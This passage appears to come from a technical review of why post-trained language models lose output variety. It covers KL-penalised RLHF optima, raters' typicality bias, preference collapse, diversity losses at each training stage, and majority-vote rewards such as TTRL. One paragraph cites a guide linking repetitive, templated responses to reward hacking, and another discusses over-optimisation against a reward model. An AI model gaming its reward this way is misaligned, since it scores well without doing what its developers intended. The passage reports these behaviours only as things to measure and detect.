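In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues put their typicality term into this formula. If raters' judgments contain α log π_ref as well as the true quality r_true, dividing by β and taking the exponential turns that term into π_ref raised to the power α/β. The reference model's own probability is already there, so the two combine:

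π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is zero, γ is 1 and the reference probabilities enter unchanged. If α is positive, γ exceeds 1, which makes probable responses more probable and improbable ones less probable. Lowering the temperature when a model samples its words has the same effect.

Suppose the reference model produces three equally good jokes about coffee, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is 0.57, the HelpSteer estimate, and β is 0.1, then γ is 6.7. Raising the three probabilities to that power and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 96.6%, 3.2% and 0.2%. The chance that two requests produce the same joke rises from 38% to 93%.

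The raters in this example have only a mild preference. They would choose the first joke over the second 57% of the time and over the third 63% of the time. Since the jokes are equally good, quality doesn't offset this preference, and the tenth power amplifies it into a large difference in how often the model tells each joke. The model would tell the third joke as often as the first only if the third were funny enough that raters preferred it about 65% of the time on quality alone.

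### Tokens and whole responses

The example applies α to whole responses, although the HelpSteer estimate is for the average log-probability per token. If raters respond to the average, the typicality term in the reward for a response of T tokens is (α/T) log π_ref, and the exponent becomes

γ = 1 + α/(βT)

For a response of 200 tokens, γ is then about 1.03 instead of 6.7. The table shows how each version affects the three jokes.

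| | First joke | Second joke | Third joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| α applied to the whole response | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| α applied to the average, 20 tokens each | 54.7% | 28.4% | 16.9% |
| α applied to the average, 200 tokens each | 50.5% | 29.8% | 19.7% |

The HelpSteer results rule out using 0.57 with whole responses. One standard deviation in average typicality is about 0.62 per token, or 123 over 200 tokens. Multiplying that by 0.57 would give the more typical response a lead of 70 points, and raters would choose it every time rather than 59% of the time.

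This objection comes from comparing the published equations, not from an experiment. The direction of the argument still holds, because any positive α makes γ greater than 1. But the objection removes the support for a γ as large as 6.7, and for the idea that raters' preference for typical text makes a model settle on one of several similar jokes. Two 200-token responses with reference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 differ by less than 0.003 in log-probability per token, which is too little for any rater to notice.

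An exponent of 1.03 can still have a large effect on responses that differ a lot in style. Raters prefer a response one standard deviation more typical than its rival at odds of 1.42 to 1. With a β of 0.1, training would multiply that response's probability relative to its rival by 1.42 to the tenth power, or about 33. So if the reference model writes both conventional and unusual responses, and they differ as much as HelpSteer's do, training would shift it strongly towards the conventional ones. The model would also lose variety, since there are fewer ways to write predictable text than unpredictable text, but it could still tell many different conventional jokes. On this reading, typicality bias explains generic answers better than it explains why a model gives the same answer five times in a row.

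The derivation also assumes that the model used to measure typicality is the same as the reference model. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models, but the reference model in reward training is normally a fine-tuned one. If the two models assign different probabilities to the same text, the typicality term and the reference probabilities no longer combine into a single exponent. The typicality term then pushes the model being trained towards what is common in base-model text, which may not be what the fine-tuned model already produces most often.

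### An exaggerated majority

Agreement incentives and agreement filtering affect the trained model through the reward gap, so the per-token problem doesn't apply to them. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce response A or B, and 60% of raters actually prefer A. The table shows how often a fully trained model would produce A, given the reward gaps from the earlier examples. In the last row, 90% of raters guess that the majority prefers A.

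| Data | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes (gap 0.41) | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| Three raters unanimous (gap 1.22) | 77% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Votes for the expected majority (gap 2.20) | 90% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the split in the data. At β = 0.5, it gives the less popular response 31% of the time when trained on honest votes, but only 1.2% of the time when voters have an incentive to agree. At β = 0.1, honest votes alone reduce that response to 1.7%, so little variety is left for the incentive to remove. Pressure to agree therefore reduces variety most when the penalty is strong enough to preserve some without that pressure.

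Exaggerating a slight lean always makes the model's output narrower, but makes it blander only if most raters prefer the blander response or raters guess that most do.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, ask whether a trained model could give each response as often as people prefer it. They start with a reward model that accurately records a 51% to 49% preference. If training maximises this reward with no penalty, the trained model always gives the response that 51% prefer.

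The usual penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it introduces the reference model's biases. Even at β = 1, the trained model matches the raters only if the reference model assigns equal probability to all the responses. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, but the reference model produces B four times as often as A. The trained model's odds for A are then 1.5 × 0.25, so it produces A only 27% of the time. If the reference model instead produces A four times as often as B, the trained model produces A 86% of the time. Xiao and colleagues prove that neither a perfect reward model nor replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence with others from a broad family would remove this bias. They acknowledge that stopping training early reduces it, but this doesn't correct the training target.

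They call the extreme case preference collapse. If the reference model almost never gives one of two responses, the trained model will almost never give it either, however many raters like it. To see how common this is, they used Llama-2-7B to generate two random responses to each of many prompts, then compared the probabilities of the two responses. One response usually had nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. The same happened with a smaller model, OPT-1.3B.

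Xiao and colleagues are unsure of the cause but suspect differences in length. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of one half, ten extra tokens make a response about 1,000 times less probable. This also makes the test a poor measure of lost variety. If a user asks for a drink recommendation, a model could recommend tea half the time and coffee half the time, in thousands of different wordings, and any two of those wordings might still have very unequal probabilities. The variety that matters to the user depends on the total probability of all the responses that recommend tea.

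The proposed remedy changes the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that the usual penalty has two parts:

−D(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref(y|x)]

H(π) is the entropy of the model's output, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, and the average is over responses from π. The first part rewards variety, and the second rewards responses that are probable under the reference model. Xiao and colleagues' preference matching keeps the first part and drops the second. The optimal probabilities are then proportional to exp(r), so a 60% to 40% preference between two responses leads the model to give them in that ratio.

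Without the pull towards the reference model, however, OPT-1.3B began to write gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. The model has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, and nearly all sequences of them are meaningless. The reward model had learned from readable responses and didn't reliably give nonsense a low enough score. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new penalty only to responses that are reasonably probable under the reference model, and kept the old one for the rest.

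They measured success by how far the trained model's preferences between pairs of responses diverged from the reward model's. With β at 1, the divergence for Llama-2-7B was 2.23 after standard training and 1.57 after the modified version. For OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. The modified models were closer to the reward model but still diverged noticeably from it. The measure also doesn't show whether readers found the modified models' responses more varied.

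A model that matches its data also reproduces any distortion in them. Suppose 60% of people prefer a response, but 90% of raters vote for it because they are trying to pick the majority's choice. A model that matches the votes gives that response 90% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* makes a similar point about typicality bias, which remains even with more preference data and a perfectly estimated reward. Matching is also a sensible goal only for matters of taste. If 10% of raters choose a wrong answer about the boiling point of water, the model shouldn't give that answer 10% of the time.

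### Collapse without biased data

If the raters are honest, have no preference for typical text and face no pressure to agree, the optimum depends on whether the rewards are exactly equal.

If two responses have equal rewards, the trained model keeps them in the same proportion as the reference model did, whatever the value of β. With no typicality bias, the three equally good jokes stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, so training neither narrows the choice among them nor makes the rare joke more common. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasise that rare responses stay rare, because training in mathematics and code often gives every correct answer the same reward. If one correct solution starts out 1,000 times as common as another, it is still 1,000 times as common at the optimum.

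If two responses' rewards differ slightly, training with a small β makes the model give the higher-reward one almost every time. A joke that wins 55% of comparisons because it is slightly funnier makes up 88% of the output at β = 0.1, if the reference model told both jokes equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, a lead of 0.1 points makes a response more than 10^43 times as likely as one the reference model gave equally often. On the Bradley-Terry scale, even with Xiao and colleagues' 51% majority, the preferred response would be more than 10^17 times as likely as the other.

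*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives a probability above zero to every response that the reference model does. The mathematics is correct, but it only rules out a probability of exactly zero. A response with a probability of 10^−17 meets that condition, and in practice no user will ever see it.

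*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the objective's first term. Maximising average reward pushes the model towards few outcomes, and the penalty only counteracts this pressure, so developers have to tune β carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability that the model already gives it, so that common outcomes earn less. The penalty then no longer has to prevent collapse and only determines how close the model stays to its starting point.

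GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case with a task that doesn't involve human preferences. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with several values of β and different random seeds. In all but one of the standard runs, the model ended up producing only one number. In most of these runs that number was 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

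The closed-form optimum explains only part of this result. With equal rewards, every run should have kept the starting proportions of 1s and 2s. A few evidently settled on 2, so chance during training must have mattered too. A model learns from its own samples, so a number that happens to come up more often early on receives more rewards, which makes it more likely to come up again.

The same researchers then changed the reward so that the optimum would be varied. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks one good response as an anchor and gives every other response above a quality threshold the reward

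r(anchor) + β × (log π_ref(anchor) − log π_ref(y))

The bonus exactly offsets the reference model's preference for the anchor, so all the good responses are equally likely at the optimum. If the first coffee joke is the anchor and β is 0.1, the third joke gets a bonus of 0.09 points. In the number task, many MARA runs produced 1s and 2s about equally often and still learned the right format. The data and the model were the same as before, so the reward must have caused much of the collapse.

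Details of the training algorithm can add to the narrowing. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, generates a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GRPO to train a model to draw outcomes from a stated distribution, with a reward that depended on how often the rest of the group had produced the same outcome. They proved that with this reward, subtracting the average pushes the model towards fewer outcomes. But with groups of 64, this shifts the optimum by at most 1.6 percentage points, far too little to explain a model that always tells the same joke.

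The optimiser can thus produce a very narrow output from unbiased data, especially at a low β, but it can't make that output generic on its own. It amplifies whichever response leads, and where rewards are tied, the reference model's most likely response stays the most likely. For the output to be bland, a lean towards blandness has to come from the raters, the reward model or the reference model's existing tendencies.

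### When the reward model overrates generic text

Training applies the same formula to a reward model's mistakes as to the raters' preferences. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models tend to overrate vague responses. If a reward model gives a vague response an undeserved lead of 0.2 points over a rival, training with β at 0.1 multiplies its odds against that rival by about seven. The finished model could then be vague even though its raters preferred specific answers.

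Over-optimisation means training so hard against a reward model that its score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. GX-Chen and colleagues give a small example in an experiment with chat responses. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, and with two versions of MARA, then scored the results with a second reward model not used in training.

| | Score from the training reward model | Score from the second reward model | Distinct kinds of response |
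|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

RLOO scored highest on the reward model it was trained on, but both versions of MARA scored higher than it on the second reward model. This would be consistent with over-optimisation, but several of the differences could be due to chance, since the margins of error are about 0.1 for the second score and 0.25 for the number of distinct responses. The standard algorithms hardly reduced the number of distinct responses, unlike in the number task, where outputs collapsed.

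*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) associates repetitive responses with reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. It recommends tracking the entropy of the responses, the share of word sequences that are unique, and the spread of the rewards. If all three fall together, the model is probably collapsing. A template that scores well on every prompt would cause this pattern, and it would have to be generic to fit them all.

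More accurate reward models would reduce this problem, but they would learn the raters' own lean towards typical text more faithfully. Developers who see bland outputs therefore need to know which of the two is the cause. One test is to show people pairs of responses where the reward model scores the blander one much higher. If people also prefer the blander response, the lean is in their preferences, and a better reward model won't remove it.

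## How much variety is lost, and at which training stage

Raters' choices between responses can't explain any variety a model loses during supervised fine-tuning, because developers don't use preference data until after that stage. Several developers have released their models after each training stage, so researchers can measure the loss at each one. The results depend a good deal on how researchers measure variety.

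### Four measures of variety

Here are two invented sets of replies to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time".

| One idea in different words | Different ideas in the same words |
|---|---|
| Time is a river | Time is a river |
| The hours flow past us | Time is a thief |
| Days drift slowly downstream | Time is a weaver |
| We float on passing years | Time is a fire |

The simplest measure of variety is the share of n-grams, or runs of n words, that are distinct. The left-hand set contains 14 two-word runs, all distinct, so it scores 100%. The right-hand set contains 12, but "time is" and "is a" recur in every line, so only six are distinct and it scores 50%. The left-hand set therefore scores higher, even though it contains one idea and the right-hand set contains four.

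Embedding distance is meant to compare the meanings of responses. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Embedding distance is 1 minus the average similarity across all pairs of responses. For example, if three responses have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the embedding distance is 0.4. This measure can detect that describing time as a river is similar to describing hours that flow. But all metaphors about time share a topic and a form, so two responses can have a high similarity and still express different ideas.

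A third option is to group the responses by meaning and count the groups, which gives one for the left-hand set and four for the right. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) annotated 1,100 pairs of responses in *NoveltyBench* and measure a model's novelty by the number of such groups among its samples.

The amount of variety measured depends on the rule for deciding which answers mean the same thing. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, collected ten answers to each of 790 factual questions from an instruction-trained model. Grouping answers by overlap in wording put all ten in one group for 40% of the questions, while grouping them by embeddings did so for 79%. A stricter rule, which required each answer to imply the other, did so for between 6% and 9% of a subset of 200 questions, compared with 28.5% for the wording rule on the same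 subset.

Counting groups also ignores their sizes. If eight responses out of ten compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver, the count is three, the same as for an even split. Entropy, the average of −log₂ p over the responses, where p is the share of responses with the same idea, takes size into account. It is 0.92 bits for the uneven set and 1.58 bits for an even three-way split. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of ideas, which is 1.9 for the uneven set and 3 for the even split. Entropy still depends on how the responses are grouped, and it is 2 bits for both sets in the table when responses are grouped by exact wording.

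None of these measures detects whether an answer is generic, so four different jokes could score well on all of them even if each would suit any drink.

### Tuned models and their base models

Some of the first evidence came from an informal post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, in which Janus asked two OpenAI models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, whereas text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the sampling temperature didn't help. At 1.4, text-davinci-002 still gave much the same answer about whether bugs are real, and at 1.9 its output soon became nonsense. Janus first blamed RLHF, but OpenAI had not used it on this model. The post is therefore good evidence that some kind of instruction training narrowed the model's outputs, but it doesn't show which kind.

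A 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the study found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both among responses to one prompt and across prompts, but did not meaningfully change the variety of responses to general instructions.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, kept the base model fixed and varied the later training. They compared Llama 3.1 with Meta's tuned version and with three stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, all the tuned models favoured 7, and Meta's version gave it most of the time. The base models favoured 7 only slightly.

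The models also played hide and seek. In each round, the model picked one of seven hiding places, and an opponent that knew the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. A player who hides at random wins about 86% of the time. The base model with 70 billion parameters won 76% of its rounds, while the tuned versions won between 31% and 53%.

Some tuned models can describe a distribution correctly but fail to sample from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A every time, but it gave the right percentages when asked once to describe the distribution. When the researchers asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, 78% of the answers were 42.

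A model can favour an answer even when the prompt makes that answer almost always wrong. When Arabi and colleagues told a small tuned model that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 68%. Perhaps this is because "heads" is the conventional word to say first.

Models' fiction shows a narrowness similar to that of their coin flips. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages, some with instructions or methods meant to vary the names. Without these, a model's most common name, often Elara or Elias, belonged to more than a fifth of its characters on average. Two characters drawn at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time. In the French stories, 16.6% of the characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of babies born in France.

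Letting models reason before writing did not reduce the repetition. Mozo Quesada and colleagues did not compare the models with their base versions, so these figures don't show how much of the repetition came from later training. Birth registers are also an imperfect standard for fiction because novelists have their own favourite names.

### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same motto, beginning "Empower Your Journey", when asked for one for a social media page about success and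 wealth.

Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how similar responses with different ideas would be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8. In the original study, pairs of responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after allowing for the shared prompt.

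Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which models' metaphors about time appeared to form two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time and had an AI model record what each response compared time to. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared it to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. In responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%.

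The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but most of the models do seem to use the same metaphor for time. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it exaggerates the general lack of variety. Neither study asked people for metaphors, and many people might also say that time is a river.

*NoveltyBench* tested 20 leading models and found that their outputs were significantly less varied than those of human writers. Larger models often produced less varied outputs than smaller ones from the same family.

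Models may be similar because companies hire raters with similar tastes. Jiang and colleagues instead suggest that the models share sources of training data, or that some are trained on the output of others. They could not check these explanations because the companies don't publish enough about their data.

### Losses by stage

The most detailed comparison of stages is *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). It covers the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose data and intermediate versions are public. One version, Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers, while another, Instruct, answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, removed the reasoning, and measured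 the embedding distance between the final answers.

The table compares their results with those from other studies. OLMo 2 is an earlier family from the same developer, and Zephyr is a tuned version of Mistral 7B. Jang and colleagues measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the requested distribution, so theirs is the only row where a higher number is worse.

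| Model and measure | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, embedding distance relative to base (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, same measure | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| OLMo 2, distance from requested distribution (Jang and colleagues) | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| Tülu 3 8B, rounds of hide and seek won (West and Potts) | 66.9% | 40.9% | 25.0% | 22.4% |
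| Tülu 3 8B, distinct answers out of ten (Liu) | 9.46 | 9.02 | not measured | 9.31 |
| Zephyr, distinct answers out of ten (Liu) | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | no such stage |

In every row, at least two fifths of the final loss had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The share is 41% for OLMo 2, about half for Zephyr, and 58% for Instruct and the hide-and-seek test. Think had lost as much variety by then as it had by the end of training. Raters' preferences between responses therefore can't account for the whole loss in any of these models.

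Liu blames DPO for the narrowing of Zephyr's answers, although the average number of distinct answers fell by about 0.6 both in supervised fine-tuning and in DPO. The main evidence is the share of questions for which all ten of the model's answers were in a single group. That share rose from zero to 1.5% (three of 200 questions) after supervised fine-tuning and to 4% (eight questions) after DPO. Liu also cites a stronger result from Zhang and colleagues, whose measure of diversity fell from 20.8% to 10.8% after DPO.

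The choice of test matters a great deal, since the two Tülu rows cover the same models, yet one suggests a severe loss of variety and the other almost none. Liu's questions were factual and the grouping of answers depended on wording, so ten rephrasings of one answer could count as ten answers. In hide and seek, the model chooses from a fixed list of places, so rephrasing can't make its choices look more varied. Answer length also affects Liu's measure. For another model, Qwen3-14B, the average number of distinct answers rose from 3.0 to 8.3 when the maximum length increased from 40 to 200 tokens.

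Karouzos and colleagues found a similar gap between wording and meaning. On creative writing prompts, Olmo 3 Think produced stories with more varied wording than the base model's, but more similar meanings. An n-gram diversity measure adjusted for length rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

DPO usually reduces variety further. It lowered Instruct's variety by 23 percentage points and Think's, which was already much lower, by only 4. On three sets of mathematics and coding tasks, it slightly increased Think's variety.

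These losses can't be traced directly to human raters either. Zephyr's developers used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 chose the preferred responses, and the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct included pairs judged by GPT models. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with human feedback, so people's preferences, including any produced by pressure to agree, may have reached these models indirectly. But the comparisons provide little evidence of what raters who are paid or hired for agreement would add to the losses.

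Reinforcement learning with checkable answers had a small effect in most of these comparisons. On average, it raised Think's variety by 4 points and lowered Instruct's by 5, but some changes were larger. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's variety at this stage, probably because the reward favoured the model's most common correct method.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, skipping fine-tuning and DPO. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. Models rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99%, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%. But RL-Zero models were much less capable, solving between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. They may have stayed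 varied partly because training had changed them less.

### Fine-tuning examples

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its examples, so examples with little variety should produce a model with little variety. Olmo 3 Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Its variety fell most on questions of values and opinion, where two sources are least likely to cover the range of human views. Olmo 3 Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on examples from more sources. On the median task, it regained 40% of the variety Think had lost.

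This fits the idea that more sources preserve more variety, but Karouzos and colleagues did not vary the number of sources alone. The new examples also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning, and any further training might have made Think's outputs more varied.

Researchers can sometimes trace a recurring story to particular training examples. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno, who linked one model's tendency to write stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A model can learn the name Elias from thousands of examples even if raters don't favor it.

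Jang and colleagues offer more evidence that models can lose variety without preference training. Mistral 7B's developers say they tuned it with supervised fine-tuning and no RLHF, yet the tuned version's distance from requested distributions was 0.45, compared with 0.20 for the base model. Extra training alone doesn't seem to be responsible. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mainly to improve its coding, scored 0.17, slightly better than the base model's 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.54.

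Jang and colleagues then varied the strength of the tuning. They took the difference between the tuned and base models' weights, the numbers that training changes, and added between 0% and 125% of it to the base model. For OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning, the distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.236 with no tuning to 0.317 at full strength and 0.410 at 125%. For Qwen2.5, full-strength tuning raised the average probability of the model's most likely answer from 59% to 95%.

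Human raters might still have influenced the fine-tuning stage indirectly. GPT-4 and other models that wrote examples for Olmo 3 Instruct had already gone through their own preference training, and could have passed on a style that raters liked. People who write examples by hand may also choose safe answers to satisfy a reviewer. Both effects are plausible, but the comparisons by stage don't measure either.

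### Chat templates and small samples

A chat template is the fixed text and markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that structured templates significantly reduce the variety of meanings and topics in the responses of instruction-tuned models. The paper compares these templates only with simpler prompts and relies on automatic measures.

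Janus had noticed something similar in 2022. Questions and instructions were very likely to trigger repetitive answers from text-davinci-002, whereas a prompt that imitated a Python program produced a fairly even spread of random numbers. Putting the same code in a chat format made the spread much less even.

Templates complicate comparisons with base models, which normally receive plain text. West and Potts used the format that suited each model, so some of the difference between their base and tuned models may come from the prompt. The template can't explain everything, because Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed while adjusting the weights and still found large differences.

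A small training set can also reduce variety. Suppose half of all people answer yes to a question and half answer no, and a model learns the proportions from only two of them. Half the time, the two people give the same answer, and the model learns to give only that answer. The other half of the time, it learns the correct split. Two responses from such a model therefore agree 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for two people chosen at random.

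Real models already have a spread of answers before this training, so they can end up too varied as well as too uniform. A small amount of training may leave a model too varied if it started with a wider spread of answers than people give. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large social surveys. For three of the models, before further training, two responses to the same question matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did (median across questions). After enough training on real answers, all four models were close to the human level. On programming problems, some of the models started out more varied than human programmers and others less varied, and training moved both groups towards the human level.

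The paper also proves that the gap between the model's chance of repeating itself and the target's can't exceed the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target to the model. If the divergence is 0.01, the two chances differ by at most 10 percentage points. So supervised fine-tuning doesn't inevitably narrow a model. With enough data, it reproduces the variety of its examples, which is better if thousands of people wrote them than if two models did.

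### Variety among good answers

Some of the lost variety would not have helped users. For Liu's question about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the tuned model answered all ten times that they pass through the body harmlessly. More varied answers could have included false ones, such as that a melon would grow in the stomach.

When measuring variety, it is useful to count only the good responses. Suppose a base model tells ten different jokes, two of them funny, and a tuned model tells five, all funny. Total variety has halved, but the user has five good jokes to choose from instead of two. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) finds that preference-tuned models retain more diversity among high-quality outputs.

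Karouzos and colleagues' results are less favourable to the tuned models. They measured the drop in embedding distance among all of a model's answers, then among only its correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained when they excluded wrong answers. The figure was between 57% and 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of coding problems and less than 10% for another. On some tasks, then, much of the apparent loss of variety occurred because the models gave fewer wrong answers, while on others the correct answers themselves became more alike.

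Creative writing can't be sorted into correct and wrong answers. On story prompts, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 for the Olmo 3 base model to about 2.6 for the Think and Instruct versions. An AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. Base models often write badly, so the tuned models' stories are probably better, but AI judges tend to favour predictable text and may exaggerate the improvement.

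In each of four contests run by West and Potts, participants compared short poems on the same topic, five from a base model and five from each of two tuned models. In separate comparisons, they judged which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. The base model wrote the poem rated most original in all four contests, but never the one rated most pleasant. Preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

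The correlations are rough because each contest had only 15 poems, and in one contest people did prefer a base model's poem to all the others. The researchers aimed to pay about $15 an hour and mention no bonus for agreement, so participants had no evident reason to guess one another's answers. They still tended to choose the pleasant poem over the original one.

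## What happens when agreement is itself the reward

None of the comparisons of training stages varied the pressure to agree, but other researchers have made agreement the whole reward. With a majority-vote reward, a model answers the same question several times, and each answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. This lets developers train on questions they have no answer key for.

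In these experiments, the parties that agree are usually samples from a single model, and most of the questions are math problems with one right answer. The results can therefore show what happens when a model is trained with a reward for agreement, but not how people respond to an incentive to agree.

### Eight answers to one question

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced a well-known version called test-time reinforcement learning. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times, and its final answers are 12, 12, 15, 12, 9, 12, 15 and 12. Training then works as follows:

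1. A program extracts the final answer from each response and ignores the reasoning.
2. It counts five 12s, two 15s and one 9, so 12 becomes the label.
3. The five responses that end in 12 get a reward of 1, and the other three get 0.
4. The GRPO algorithm subtracts the average reward, 0.625, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.48. Each majority response ends up with +0.77 and each of the others with −1.29.
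5. Training makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. When the problem comes up again, the updated model gives new answers and the program takes a new vote.

Zuo and colleagues used 64 responses for each vote and trained on 32 of them. No step checks whether 12 is correct.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show that each round of training, if it reached its optimum, would multiply the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). With β at 1, the share of 12s would rise from 62.5% to 82%, then 92%, then 97%. Real rounds go only part of the way to the optimum, but He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and every round makes it more likely, its probability still approaches 100%. At that limit, different ways of reaching the answer keep their original proportions, so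 in theory the model could still solve the problem by several methods.

### Higher accuracy, fewer different answers

Zuo and colleagues trained models on the questions from standard tests without showing them the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

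Rewarding agreement can raise accuracy because correct answers match each other, while wrong answers often differ. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and seven wrong answers 10% of the time each. The most common answer among many samples is nearly always right, so training the model towards that answer can bring its accuracy close to 100%. This also raises the chance that two samples agree from 16% to nearly 100%, so the model's answers become much less varied.

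The model in this example lost only wrong answers, but in practice it can lose correct ones too. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured how often Qwen3-4B-Base was right on one try and how often at least one of 16 tries was right. The table gives both percentages, with the one-try figure first. EVOL-RL, their own method, adds a reward for novelty to the majority vote.

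| Training questions | Test questions | Before training | TTRL | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 79.3 / 83.2 | 79.8 / 93.8 |
| MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 10.0 / 28.0 | 19.0 / 43.2 |
| AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 20.6 / 40.9 |
| AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 17.1 / 42.0 |

After training with TTRL on the AIME 2024 problems, the model did no better with 16 tries than with one. It evidently solved five of the 30 problems on every try and never solved the others. Before training, it had found a correct answer to about a third of the 30 within 16 tries.

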